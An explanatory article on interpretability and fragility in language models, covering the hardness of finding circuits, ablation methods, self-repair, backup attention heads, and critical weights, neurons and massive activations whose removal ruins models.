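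One of their proofs turns a problem about acquaintances into a problem about circuits. The first problem, called CLIQUE, is to decide whether a group of people contains k people who all know one another. Computer scientists have long known that it is NP-hard when k can be any size. The network in the proof has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances, and one output neuron. The input switches on every person neuron. A pair neuron adds up the signals from its two people and subtracts 1, so it fires only if both are on. For k = 3, the output neuron adds up the signals from the pair neurons and subtracts 2, so it fires only if at least three of them are on.

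Suppose the full network's output neuron fires, and we want a circuit of at most eight neurons that still makes it fire. The circuit needs the input neuron, the output neuron and three pair neurons, which leaves room for three neurons that represent people. Three people can form three pairs of acquaintances only if they all know each other. Finding the circuit therefore solves the acquaintance puzzle, so a fast method for finding small circuits in any network would also solve every such puzzle fast.

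Some questions about a network are much easier than others. For a single given input, the results include these:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Easy |
| Can a circuit below a given size reproduce the output? | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Can removing a set of neurons below a given size change the output? | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | Hard (coNP-complete), but feasible if the group is small |
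| What is one working circuit, and one neuron it cannot lose? | Easy |

Progress in the field fits this pattern fairly well. Researchers have learned the most about what single neurons respond to, which is one of the easy questions, and much less about how neurons work together. Two of the hard questions are about damage to the network. A fast general method for finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes an output is unlikely to exist, and Adolfi and colleagues found that even good approximate answers are hard to get. Using a shallow network does not make the problem easier.

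Finding a small circuit appears to be harder when it must work on every input. Anyone can check a circuit on one input by running it once, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^150 possible texts of 30 tokens. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small circuit faithful on all inputs belongs to a class of problems that complexity theorists believe is even harder. They think this is part of why explanations that look right on one dataset fail on another, as happened with the neuron in BERT.

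These results are about worst-case hardness, which means that no method is fast on every network, assuming P and NP differ. The proofs use networks built to encode hard puzzles, and trained networks might be easier. Chip designers, for example, routinely solve very large cases of SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of logical conditions, because real chips are not worst cases. For a single input, researchers can translate the search for a small circuit into SAT and use the same software.

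Adolfi and colleagues doubt that circuits are easy to find in trained networks. They point out that existing methods often disagree with each other and find circuits that do not behave like the full model. This is weak evidence that the problem is hard in practice, because crude methods could produce the same results. They also write that hardness "should not paralyze" the field.

A less demanding goal is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break it, though it may also contain many neurons that do nothing. A simple way to find one starts with listing the neurons and supposing they are removed in order. The output is right before any are removed and presumably wrong once all are gone, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about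 20 tests for a million neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a related approach. It defines several grades of minimal circuit and presents automatic ways to search for them with provable guarantees.

Many hardness results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026, but most of the ones discussed here did not. The main proofs assume that P differs from NP and that FPT differs from W[1]. The second assumption means roughly that problems like the acquaintance puzzle stay hard even when k is small compared with the group. Neither conjecture has been refuted, but the second has lost some support because the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied it. The proof sketch for another set of results, about methods that may occasionally fail, relies on several other conjectures without listing them, so someone should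 recheck those results.

The refutation does not make the searches practical either. A method that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would be fast enough to refute the old hypothesis, but for n = 1,000,000 it would still need about 2^50,000 steps.

### How much understanding an intervention needs

Most of these arguments, where they succeed, are about understanding a model completely, but changing a model usually requires much less. For example, an engineer can protect Llama-7B during rounding by leaving its critical weight unrounded, which requires knowing where that weight is but nothing about the other seven billion. Gene editing is similar. Park accepts that biologists have learned to predict some effects of changing a genome through immense trial and error, although they are still far from fully understanding it and should expect side effects.

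Engineers need more understanding to check an edit for side effects. A few tests can confirm that the edit did what it was meant to do. Engineers need many more tests to be confident that it did nothing else, and no number of ordinary tests can prove this for every possible text.

Guaranteeing that nothing will break a model is even harder, because the guarantee must cover every combination of changes as well as every text. Rare cases and the difficulty of searching are serious obstacles, but people can sometimes get a guarantee by narrowing the question. For example, a computer can check that an output survives any combination of removals from a group of 20 neurons by trying about a million combinations, which is feasible. For 100 neurons, it would have to try about 10^30, which is not.

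Fragility depends on how often a model fails, and engineers can estimate that without understanding the model. If they draw 1,000 changes at random from those the model will encounter in use, and none causes a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. None of the five arguments rules out such an estimate, provided that the engineers know which changes are likely and can recognise a failure. The estimate does not cover deliberate attacks.

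## What does disabling one part reveal about the whole?

Researchers usually disable part of a model to learn what that part does, which is harder to establish than how often the model fails. If disabling part P makes the model lose some function F, then the model needed P for F, at least on the inputs tested and given the way P was disabled. The experiment does not show whether P performs F, stores the information F depends on, or controls when F happens.

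Disabling a part can stop a task that the part only supports. Unplugging a desktop computer stops its chess program, but the power cable doesn't work out the moves. The music and the clock stop too, which suggests that the cable does something general. A part can also matter even if disabling it changes nothing. A laptop keeps playing chess when it is unplugged because it has a battery, although the cable was supplying all the power a moment earlier. We learn little from either result about how easily the computers break in other ways.

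### Transistors and video games

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) satirically imagines biologists who study radios by removing one component at a time. They find that removing one wire stops the music, trace the wire to the antenna, and name the antenna the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory then finds radios that play without the antenna but need a different part, and the two laboratories argue until someone discovers the switch that determines which part a radio uses. Lazebnik's serious complaint was that the biologists could list the effect of every removal and still be unable to repair a radio whose parts are all present but badly tuned.

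Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a similar experiment on a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They simulated the chip, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
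|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one too many, but nothing depends on it.)

Each of 186 transistors, when disabled, stopped only one of the three games. These transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A neuroscientist who found brain cells like this might announce "Donkey Kong cells", a reading Jonas and Kording call grossly misleading. If only one of the three games uses an instruction while starting up, damaging the circuitry for that instruction will stop only that game. A fourth game that used the instruction would fail too, so which transistors seem specific to one game depends on which games the researchers chose.

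The other groups also need careful interpretation. Jonas and Kording counted a game as working if it drew its first frame, and nobody played it. A transistor that matters only later in the game would therefore appear among the 1,565 that made no difference. They also disabled each transistor by fixing it in the "on" position, which can send signals where they do not belong. Some of the 1,560 may have stopped the games by interfering with other circuits, and fixing the transistors "off" might have produced a different list.

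Something similar happens in language models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. For each task, they identified a circuit, meaning the attention heads and feedforward blocks that seemed to matter most, and set those parts to zero. For most tasks, accuracy fell by more than when they zeroed a random set of parts of the same size and type, so the model did need the circuit. But zeroing the circuit for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits consisted largely of the same feedforward blocks, which evidently support many tasks rather than one in particular.

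Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in at least half of the task's examples. Circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their parts, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

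### Sudden and permanent damage

Damage to one part can also disturb other parts that don't depend on it. In 2015 Otchy and colleagues found that suddenly silencing a brain area could impair skills that recovered after permanent removal of the same area. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes how silencing one region of a songbird's forebrain impaired the bird's behaviour by disturbing a second area downstream. The behaviour recovered once the second area had readjusted its activity.

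A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a brain area fires when its total input is above 10. It gets a signal of 3 or 5 that carries the song, plus a steady 6 from a neighbour that carries no information about the song. The total is 9 or 11, so the area fires only when the signal is 5. If someone silences the neighbour, the total drops to 3 or 5 and the area never fires. The song is lost even though the signal that carries it is intact. If the area later lowers its threshold to 4, it works again without the neighbour.

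A system can recover after losing a part that mattered, because another part may compensate. *Methods matter* gives the example of two areas in the primate brain that can each trigger eye movements. An animal that permanently loses one area has trouble moving its eyes for a while and then recovers, but the trouble persists if it loses both.

*What can we learn from inactivation studies?* reports that in studies of the auditory cortex, the worst impairments often come soon after the damage. Ablation in a language model measures only this immediate effect, because the weights stay fixed and the remaining parts cannot compensate, for example by lowering a threshold. Testing whether the model could do without the part would require retraining it with the part missing. A collapse after ablation could therefore mean that the model lost something essential, or that it lost a steady background value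 that a little retraining could have made unnecessary.

### What to put in a part's place

To disable a neuron or a layer in a running model, researchers have to replace its output with another value, because later layers still use that output in their calculations. The obvious replacement is zero, but researchers also use the part's average output over many inputs (mean ablation) or its output on some other input (resample ablation).

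Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 when the model reads a true statement and 4 when it reads a false one, so later layers have received only values near 4, 5 and 6. A researcher who wants to remove the neuron's information about truth can set it to the average, 5, which favours neither answer. Copying the value from another statement gives 4 or 6, which is normal but may be wrong for the current statement. Setting the neuron to 0 adds a misleading signal instead of removing information, because 0 is on the "false" side of the midpoint and five times as far from it as the value for a real false statement. The later layers are then off-distribution, meaning that they receive a value unlike any they received in training.

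Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. If m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on a statement and on its opposite, and Δ is the opposite's value minus the statement's own, then replacing the neuron's activation with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. For the true statement above, m = 5 and Δ = −2, so zero ablation is a dose of −5. The dose varies between pairs of statements, and the researcher usually doesn't know it. Replacing the neuron's value with an average has the same problem, because the average can be far from the midpoint of a particular pair.

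Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from disabling a part into "deletion", the loss of the part's information about the input, and "spoofing", the harm done by the value that replaces the part's output. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model least. Any constant deletes the part's information about the input, so any extra harm from using zero instead of the best constant must come from spoofing.

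Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Replacing the output of a typical attention head or feedforward block with the best constant did only 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using its average output, and 18% as much as using its output from other inputs. So nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation had nothing to do with losing information about the sentence. The test may understate the damage a little, because Li and Janson chose the constant to suit this kind of sentence, but that is unlikely to account for a ninefold difference.

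Zero ablation, which disables a part by setting its output to zero, can make irrelevant parts look important. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting models down to the parts needed for one task. With zero ablation, the cut-down models had to keep more parts to perform well, probably because zeroing even an irrelevant part can give later, relevant parts inputs unlike those they normally receive.

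In tests on small image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages, probably because many units in such networks are at zero much of the time. An average can also be a value that a unit never takes. For example, a unit that is always at either −5 or 5 has an average of 0.

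Replacing a part's output with its average can also hide how much the model depends on that part. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies between inputs. If a part writes the same large number on every input, replacing that number with its average changes nothing, while replacing it with zero could ruin the model. The first result shows that the part carries no information about the input, and the second shows that other parts depend on its constant output.

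### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They first measured how much each layer directly raised the logit (the score a token gets before scores are converted to probabilities) of the model's preferred answer. They then disabled a layer by replacing its output with values from other prompts, and measured how far the logit actually fell.

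For most layers, the preferred answer's score fell by less than the disabled layer's own contribution. The researchers had expected it to fall by at least that much, since later layers would also lose whatever they used from the disabled layer. Instead, later attention layers contributed more than before, and late feedforward blocks that normally lower the preferred answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70% of the lost score. Nothing in the model's training obviously explained this. Developers sometimes switch off parts at random during training, which could teach a model to tolerate missing parts, but this model's developers had not.

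Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found that models compensate when single attention heads are disabled on ordinary text. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair makes up the other 0.3. The measured amounts were very uneven, and on some tokens the compensation was larger than the loss, so the model did better without the head.

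Some self-repair happens without any other part changing what it does. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length, which keeps the scale steady. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15 and a researcher disables a head that contributed 0.5. That leaves 14.5, but removing the head's contribution can also shorten the vector. If the vector is 2% shorter, the model divides by a number 2% smaller and the logit comes out at about 14.8, so the loss is about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling accounts for up to 30% of self-repair.

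In another mechanism, a later part of the model partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose the early part adds 1 to a logit and the later part subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net effect of 0.3. Disabling the early part also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The end of the subtraction offsets 70% of the lost contribution, which can look as if something has replaced it.

Opposing pushes are common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the contribution was removed, the next layer in some cases pushed in the same direction as the missing one. Models develop this behaviour during training, but GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models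 do not have it. GPT-2 still shows self-repair, so corrections between neighbouring layers cannot fully explain it.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is this kind of release. They gave four models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then changed the dose to these core neurons in steps and watched what later parts did. If a backup switched on only when the core failed, its contribution should stay flat while the signal weakened and then jump. Within the normal range of activations, the contributions followed roughly straight lines:

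contribution = a + γλ

Here a is the part's contribution when the core signal is neutral, and γ is the slope, or how strongly the contribution depends on that signal. If a is −0.2 and γ is −0.3, the part contributes −0.5 in the undamaged model, −0.2 when the signal is neutral and +0.1 when it is reversed. The contribution changes sign even though the part responds to the core in the same way throughout. Of the 81 later parts tested, 52 had a reliably negative γ, 16 had a reliably positive one, and 13 showed no reliable slope.

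This is good evidence for one true-or-false task but weaker evidence for language models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected parts whose weights were linked to words like "true" and "false", and because the straight lines bend outside the normal range. The distinction still matters for fragility because a model with genuine emergency backups might tolerate many kinds of damage. If its tolerance is a side effect of parts that normally oppose each other, we have less reason to expect it to extend to untested kinds of damage.

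### Backups that single tests miss

A small effect from disabling a part does not show that the part is idle. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and three attention heads are largely responsible for writing that name. The gap between the logits of the right and wrong names is 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

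This is a real-model version of the earlier example, in which either neuron P or neuron Q could make an output neuron fire. Gong and colleagues also prove that the usual measurements on an undamaged model, including the removal of one part at a time, can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a part that does nothing. They instead measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and look for heads whose removal has a larger effect when the main heads are gone. Given a random backup and a random other head, this method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the undamaged model.

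Ahmad and colleagues examined the same circuit and disagree that the backups are dormant. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed a straight line with a negative γ, so their connection to the main heads was already active before any damage. The other three did not fit this pattern, so the circuit may contain both dormant and active backups.

Gong and colleagues' method works only if researchers already know which parts to remove first. GPT-2 small has just 144 attention heads, but they form 487,344 sets of three. Without a good guess about where to start, a researcher could remove the heads one at a time, see little change each time, and wrongly conclude that the model would also keep working after losing several at once.

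## Why can removing one weight ruin a language model?

A model often keeps working after it loses a part, partly because it has backups, but the critical weight in Llama-7B does not seem to have one. Yu and colleagues tested the model with and without this weight on two collections of text and seven standard tests. For comparison, they also removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the critical one.

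| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Critical weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
| Critical weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

According to the paper's abstract, perplexity rose by three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold, but in Llama-7B it rose 214-fold on Wikipedia text and 108-fold on web text. The abstract also has accuracy falling to the level of guessing, but the damaged model scored 35% on these tests, where guessing would average about 29%. These differences hardly change the conclusion, since a 214-fold rise still ruins the model, and some models do worse. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two critical weights from OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold, from 13 to 47,951.

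Accuracy fell much more on some tests than on others. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. On PIQA, which offers two answers to questions about everyday physical tasks, it fell from 78.7% to 59.9%; random guessing would score 50%. As with OLMo-7B, the model mainly lost the ability to produce words of its own.

### From one weight to gibberish

The critical weight is in the feedforward part of Llama-7B's third layer. This part first turns the 4,096 numbers in a token's vector into 11,008 neuron activations. A matrix of weights called the down projection then combines the activations into 4,096 new numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Each weight in the down projection connects one neuron to one position in the stream. The number written to position j is

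yⱼ = x₁wⱼ₁ + x₂wⱼ₂ + … + xₙwⱼₙ

where the x's are the neurons' activations and the w's are the weights that connect them to position j.

Normally the products of weights and activations are small and partly cancel when summed. With made-up numbers, 11,000 products of size 0.002 and random sign add up to about 0.2. But suppose one neuron has an activation of 400 and its weight is 2. Their product is 800, so zeroing that weight takes the total from about 800 to about 0.2. A larger weight on a nearly inactive neuron contributes very little, so removing it can be harmless.

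In the real model, other weights must contribute something too, because the large activation shrinks by 75% and doesn't disappear.

This also gives a quick way to find critical weights. Yu and colleagues ran a single prompt through each model and looked for a layer where the input and output of the down projection both spiked. The neuron where the input spiked and the stream position where the output spiked together identify one weight. They removed that weight and repeated the search until the spikes had mostly gone. Most models had three or fewer critical weights, and the most they found was six, in Phi-3-mini. OLMo-7B has four, in four different layers, all writing to the same position in the stream.

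The large product creates a massive activation, which is thousands of times larger than typical ones. It survives because skip connections carry the stream past each layer and add the layer's output to it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early layers create them. The middle layers usually add numbers 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same positions, so they barely change the total. Near the end, one or a few layers cancel the massive activations by adding almost the same large numbers with the opposite sign.

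Removing the critical weight shifts probability towards stopwords (very common words and punctuation). Over 500 prompts, Llama-7B's probability for "the" roughly doubled, and its probability for a comma rose about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the undamaged model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at only 9.0%.

The massive activation explains only part of this damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the massive activation where it first appears, average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering roughly 42% of the loss. The 42% may be too high, because the restored scores on two of the seven tests match the undamaged model's to the second decimal, while those on the other five are far below the undamaged model's. The two matches could be a copying error in the table. Without those two tests, the recovery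 is about 31%.

Perplexity recovered even less, falling from 1,211 to 721. Measured by the training loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, this undoes only about a tenth of the damage. The weight is used in the calculation for every token, and restoring one activation doesn't restore the weight's smaller effects on the other tokens.

### Searching for critical neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest group of neurons whose removal makes perplexity at least ten times worse in each of 21 models, which had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Checking every group would take far too long, so they instead added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then set the first neuron on the list to zero, then the first two, then the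 first three, and so on until perplexity had risen tenfold.

This took between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. The scores below are for Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
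| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

When the 72-billion-parameter model collapsed, its perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, or a little over three orders of magnitude. The abstract links this collapse to a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude, but that figure comes from Gemma-7B, a model about a tenth of the size.

A model that guesses evenly among all its tokens scores about the size of its vocabulary, which is roughly 256,000 for Gemma-7B. Gemma-7B's score of 6 × 10²¹ means that it gave the correct tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of about 1 in 6 × 10²¹, so it was confidently wrong. But a model that guesses evenly is already useless for writing, so the extra 16 orders of magnitude don't make Gemma-7B much worse in practice. Qwen2.5-72B's score was well below its vocabulary size of about 152,000, and it still produced only symbols and fragments.

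Qwen2.5-32B had a much milder result than the other models, although Qin and colleagues describe collapse as universal across them. Setting 45 neurons to zero pushed it just past the tenfold threshold, and the search found no hundredfold rise within the first 1,000 neurons on the list. The model could be sturdier, or the ranking could have missed its most important neurons.

Zeroing three neurons is also a bigger change than zeroing three weights. "Neuron" here seems to mean any single number that a component of the model outputs, and most of the critical ones are outputs of a down projection. In Qwen2.5-72B, each of these outputs is a sum over 29,568 weights, so zeroing three of them cancels the contributions of about 89,000 weights, which is still only about one in 800,000 of the model's weights. The paper says the model has over 1.1 billion neurons but does not explain the count. The figure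 is several hundred times the number of neurons in the model's feedforward layers.

Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on all seven tests after losing their critical neurons. One test was multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Llama-3.3-70B answered simple questions with only backslashes, which a grader cannot match to any option. The zeros therefore show that the models could no longer write an answer, but not that they had lost everything they knew.

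### How the critical neurons work together

Qin and colleagues zeroed every combination of the four critical neurons in two of the smaller models. Removing all four from Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million. Removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, and removing any one raised it by at most about 3%. Llama-3.2-3B behaved similarly.

Any one of the four neurons seems to be enough to keep the model working, as in the earlier example of neurons P and Q. If so, these two models are robust to losing any single critical neuron and fail only when they lose all of them at once. The paper's explanation is instead that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. That fits the numbers badly, because removing one part of such a circuit should break it.

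Changing the neurons' outputs without setting them to zero was much less harmful in several cases. For Llama-3.3-70B and its seven critical neurons, Qin and colleagues report:

| Outputs multiplied by | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3.85 million |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

Halving the outputs does little damage. Reversing their signs changes them much more than zeroing them does, yet it does far less damage. The model apparently depends on these outputs being large, while their exact size and even their sign matter less. Yu and colleagues found something similar for critical weights. Amplifying them by the right amount slightly improved average accuracy in four models, for example from 70.1% to 70.5% in Llama-7B.

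*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, seems to conflict with this. It identifies "keystone neurons", which stay highly active across many kinds of task, and reports that removing a very small set of them makes a model collapse. Training mostly determines which neurons these are before any fine-tuning, but the study also concludes that the precise values of the associated weights are critical. The results may differ because keystone neurons are not the same neurons as those in Llama-3.3-70B, or because exact values matter more for difficult abilities than for perplexity.

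Models that process images as well as text have the same weakness, mostly in the part that handles language. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* reports that disabling four neurons made LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse, while InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B took a few thousand. The second figure is only an upper limit on the number needed. A better search might find a smaller set, especially since InstructBLIP's language model descends from Llama-7B, where removing one weight is enough.

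### Does every model have a critical weight?

The test by Subramanian and colleagues could not settle this, because they picked the weights by size in all five models that showed no effect. In two of the five models that did collapse, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, perplexity became infinite, which happens if the computer rounds the probability of even one correct token to zero. Accuracy on four-choice questions also fell to about 25% in both models, so the damage was not limited to one token.

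A weight's size is clearly a poor guide to whether removing it will ruin a model. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), but removing them did nothing. Qin and colleagues also studied three of the unaffected models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and found critical neurons in all of them, though the damage in Qwen2.5-1.5B was fairly mild. These models therefore do have the weakness, at least for neurons.

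A model with critical neurons may still have no single critical weight. Llama-3.2-1B still works without any three of its four critical neurons, so removing one weight from one of them should have very little effect. Testing this would require locating candidate weights by their activation spikes and removing them in combinations.

Mixture-of-experts models are a harder test of whether the weakness is general, because each token uses only a few of the experts. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) tested four open ones for Ceramic AI. All four had activation spikes that pointed to possibly critical weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently when Wesel removed those weights. Removing three weights, one in each of three experts, was enough. Researchers at Tsinghua University had already found that removing these three experts entirely makes the model collapse.

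Wesel suggests that no single weight usually becomes indispensable because training spreads the work across experts, using a penalty that stops the router from sending too many tokens to the same one. Qwen3 applies this penalty over a much larger batch of text than the other three models do, which leaves its experts more room to specialise. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on Qwen3 being the one exception among four models, and nobody has trained otherwise identical models to check it.

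The search could also have missed critical weights in the other three. After Wesel removed the candidates, spikes remained at either the input or the output of the down projection, but never at both, so the method could not identify any more candidates. The remaining spikes could come from elsewhere in the model.

Wesel generated the nonsense from Qwen3-MoE at an unusually high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. At normal settings, the damaged model often ended its message immediately. One weight per expert evidently matters a great deal, but the model kept some of its knowledge, since it still scored better than guessing on a multiple-choice test that compared the probabilities of the four answer letters.

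The models in all these studies date from 2023 to 2025. Only the companies that own the leading commercial models can run the same tests on them.

### Repairing and retraining critical weights

A weight can be critical in a finished model without being irreplaceable. In an informal experiment on OLMo-1B, one researcher zeroed a critical weight, and perplexity rose from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then froze the model and trained only a correction to the roughly 8,000 weights that write to the same position in the stream. Training for 400 steps on a laptop lowered perplexity to 25.2, undoing about 93% of the rise in loss.

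The correction compensated through many other weights rather than only restoring the missing one, and keeping only the correction's 16 largest entries made the model noticeably worse. However, the correction was trained to match the undamaged model's predictions, so the repair required a working copy of the model.

Subramanian and colleagues tested training only the critical weights. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on simple science questions, letting only a chosen set of weights change. The undamaged model got 60.7% of the four-choice questions right.

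| Weights allowed to change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 100 "super weights" | 25.3% |
| 4,096 "super weights" | 26.3% |
| About 36,900 weights, including neighbours | 25.6% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same matrices | 64.2% |
| All weights in those matrices, through coordinated changes | 68.8% |

They conclude that a weight can be important without being trainable by itself. They argue that critical weights work together with the weights around them, and that changing only the critical ones breaks that relationship. The comparison with random weights rules out the possibility that changing a few weights always fails, but it comes from a single training run.

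It's not clear how many of the trained weights were critical. The paper says in one place that the researchers picked them by size, and in another that they used the positions published by Yu and colleagues. The published list has only two positions for OLMo-1B, so it cannot have supplied 100. Most of the set was probably just large weights, which are often harmless to remove. The result may therefore be about changing many large weights at once. A gentler training schedule might also have worked better, since the loss can be much steeper in some directions than in others.

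*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* found that fine-tuning only the keystone neurons can match or beat fine-tuning the whole model, with less harm to its other abilities. This does not strictly contradict the failed experiment, which changed scattered individual weights. A neuron has thousands of weights, and training it can adjust them together.

### What massive activations do

The damage makes more sense once we know what a massive activation is for. Before each attention or feedforward part reads a vector, the model normalizes it. In most current models, this means dividing the vector by its length and multiplying by the square root of d, the number of entries:

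normalized h = √d × h / ‖h‖

Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one of size 1,000 and the rest of size 1. Its length is about 1,002, and normalization rescales it to 64, so the large entry becomes about 64 and the others shrink to about 0.064. Without the large entry, the vector's length would already be about 64, and the others would stay at about 1. Removing one number from the stream therefore makes thousands of others about 16 times larger in the next layer's input.

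This helps explain why reversing the sign of the critical neurons' outputs does less damage than zeroing them. A value of −1,000 adds as much to the vector's length as 1,000 does, so the other entries stay small. But the example doesn't explain why cutting these outputs to 30% of their normal value ruined Llama-3.3-70B, since an entry cut from 1,000 to 300 would still be dominant.

Massive activations appear almost only on the first token of a text and on some punctuation. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention treats it nearly the same way in every text. When Sun and colleagues put each token in the vocabularies of seven models in first position, more than 98% of the tokens developed massive activations. After normalization, the large entries dominate these tokens' vectors, making them nearly identical. The model can use this vector as a fixed reference point, almost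 like an extra set of weights.

Many attention heads use the first token as an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. A head has to distribute 100% of its attention among the available tokens, even when none of them is useful. If 95% goes to the first token, and that token contributes almost nothing to the head's output, the head is nearly switched off. Llama-style models have no more direct way to switch off a head.

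Removing critical weights affects attention sinks differently in different models. Yu and colleagues expected the sinks to disappear along with the critical weight, but the sinks remained even though the model no longer worked, so losing them cannot fully explain that collapse. In Qwen3-MoE, however, Wesel found that removing the critical weights did reduce attention to the first token.

### Designing massive activations out

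If massive activations exist because models need a way to rescale vectors and switch attention heads off, designers could give them a better way to do both. Sun and colleagues tested this by training versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio measures how much the model relies on attention sinks.

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
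|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra normalization after each part | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Extra normalization, with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| Gate on each head, set by the current input | 10.1 | 186 | 6.4% |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 1,884 | 41.3% |

A gate multiplies an attention head's output by a number, usually between 0 and 1, so a gate near 0 switches the head off. Adding a gate that responds to the input nearly eliminates both the sinks and the massive activations, while a fixed gate does much less. This is good evidence that the sinks had been reducing heads' output depending on the input. Extra normalization shrinks the massive activations but leaves the sinks almost as common as before, so the model can maintain sinks without such large activations.

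None of these changes made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Massive activations also depend on how the model is trained. Turning off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, raised the largest activation to 12,275.

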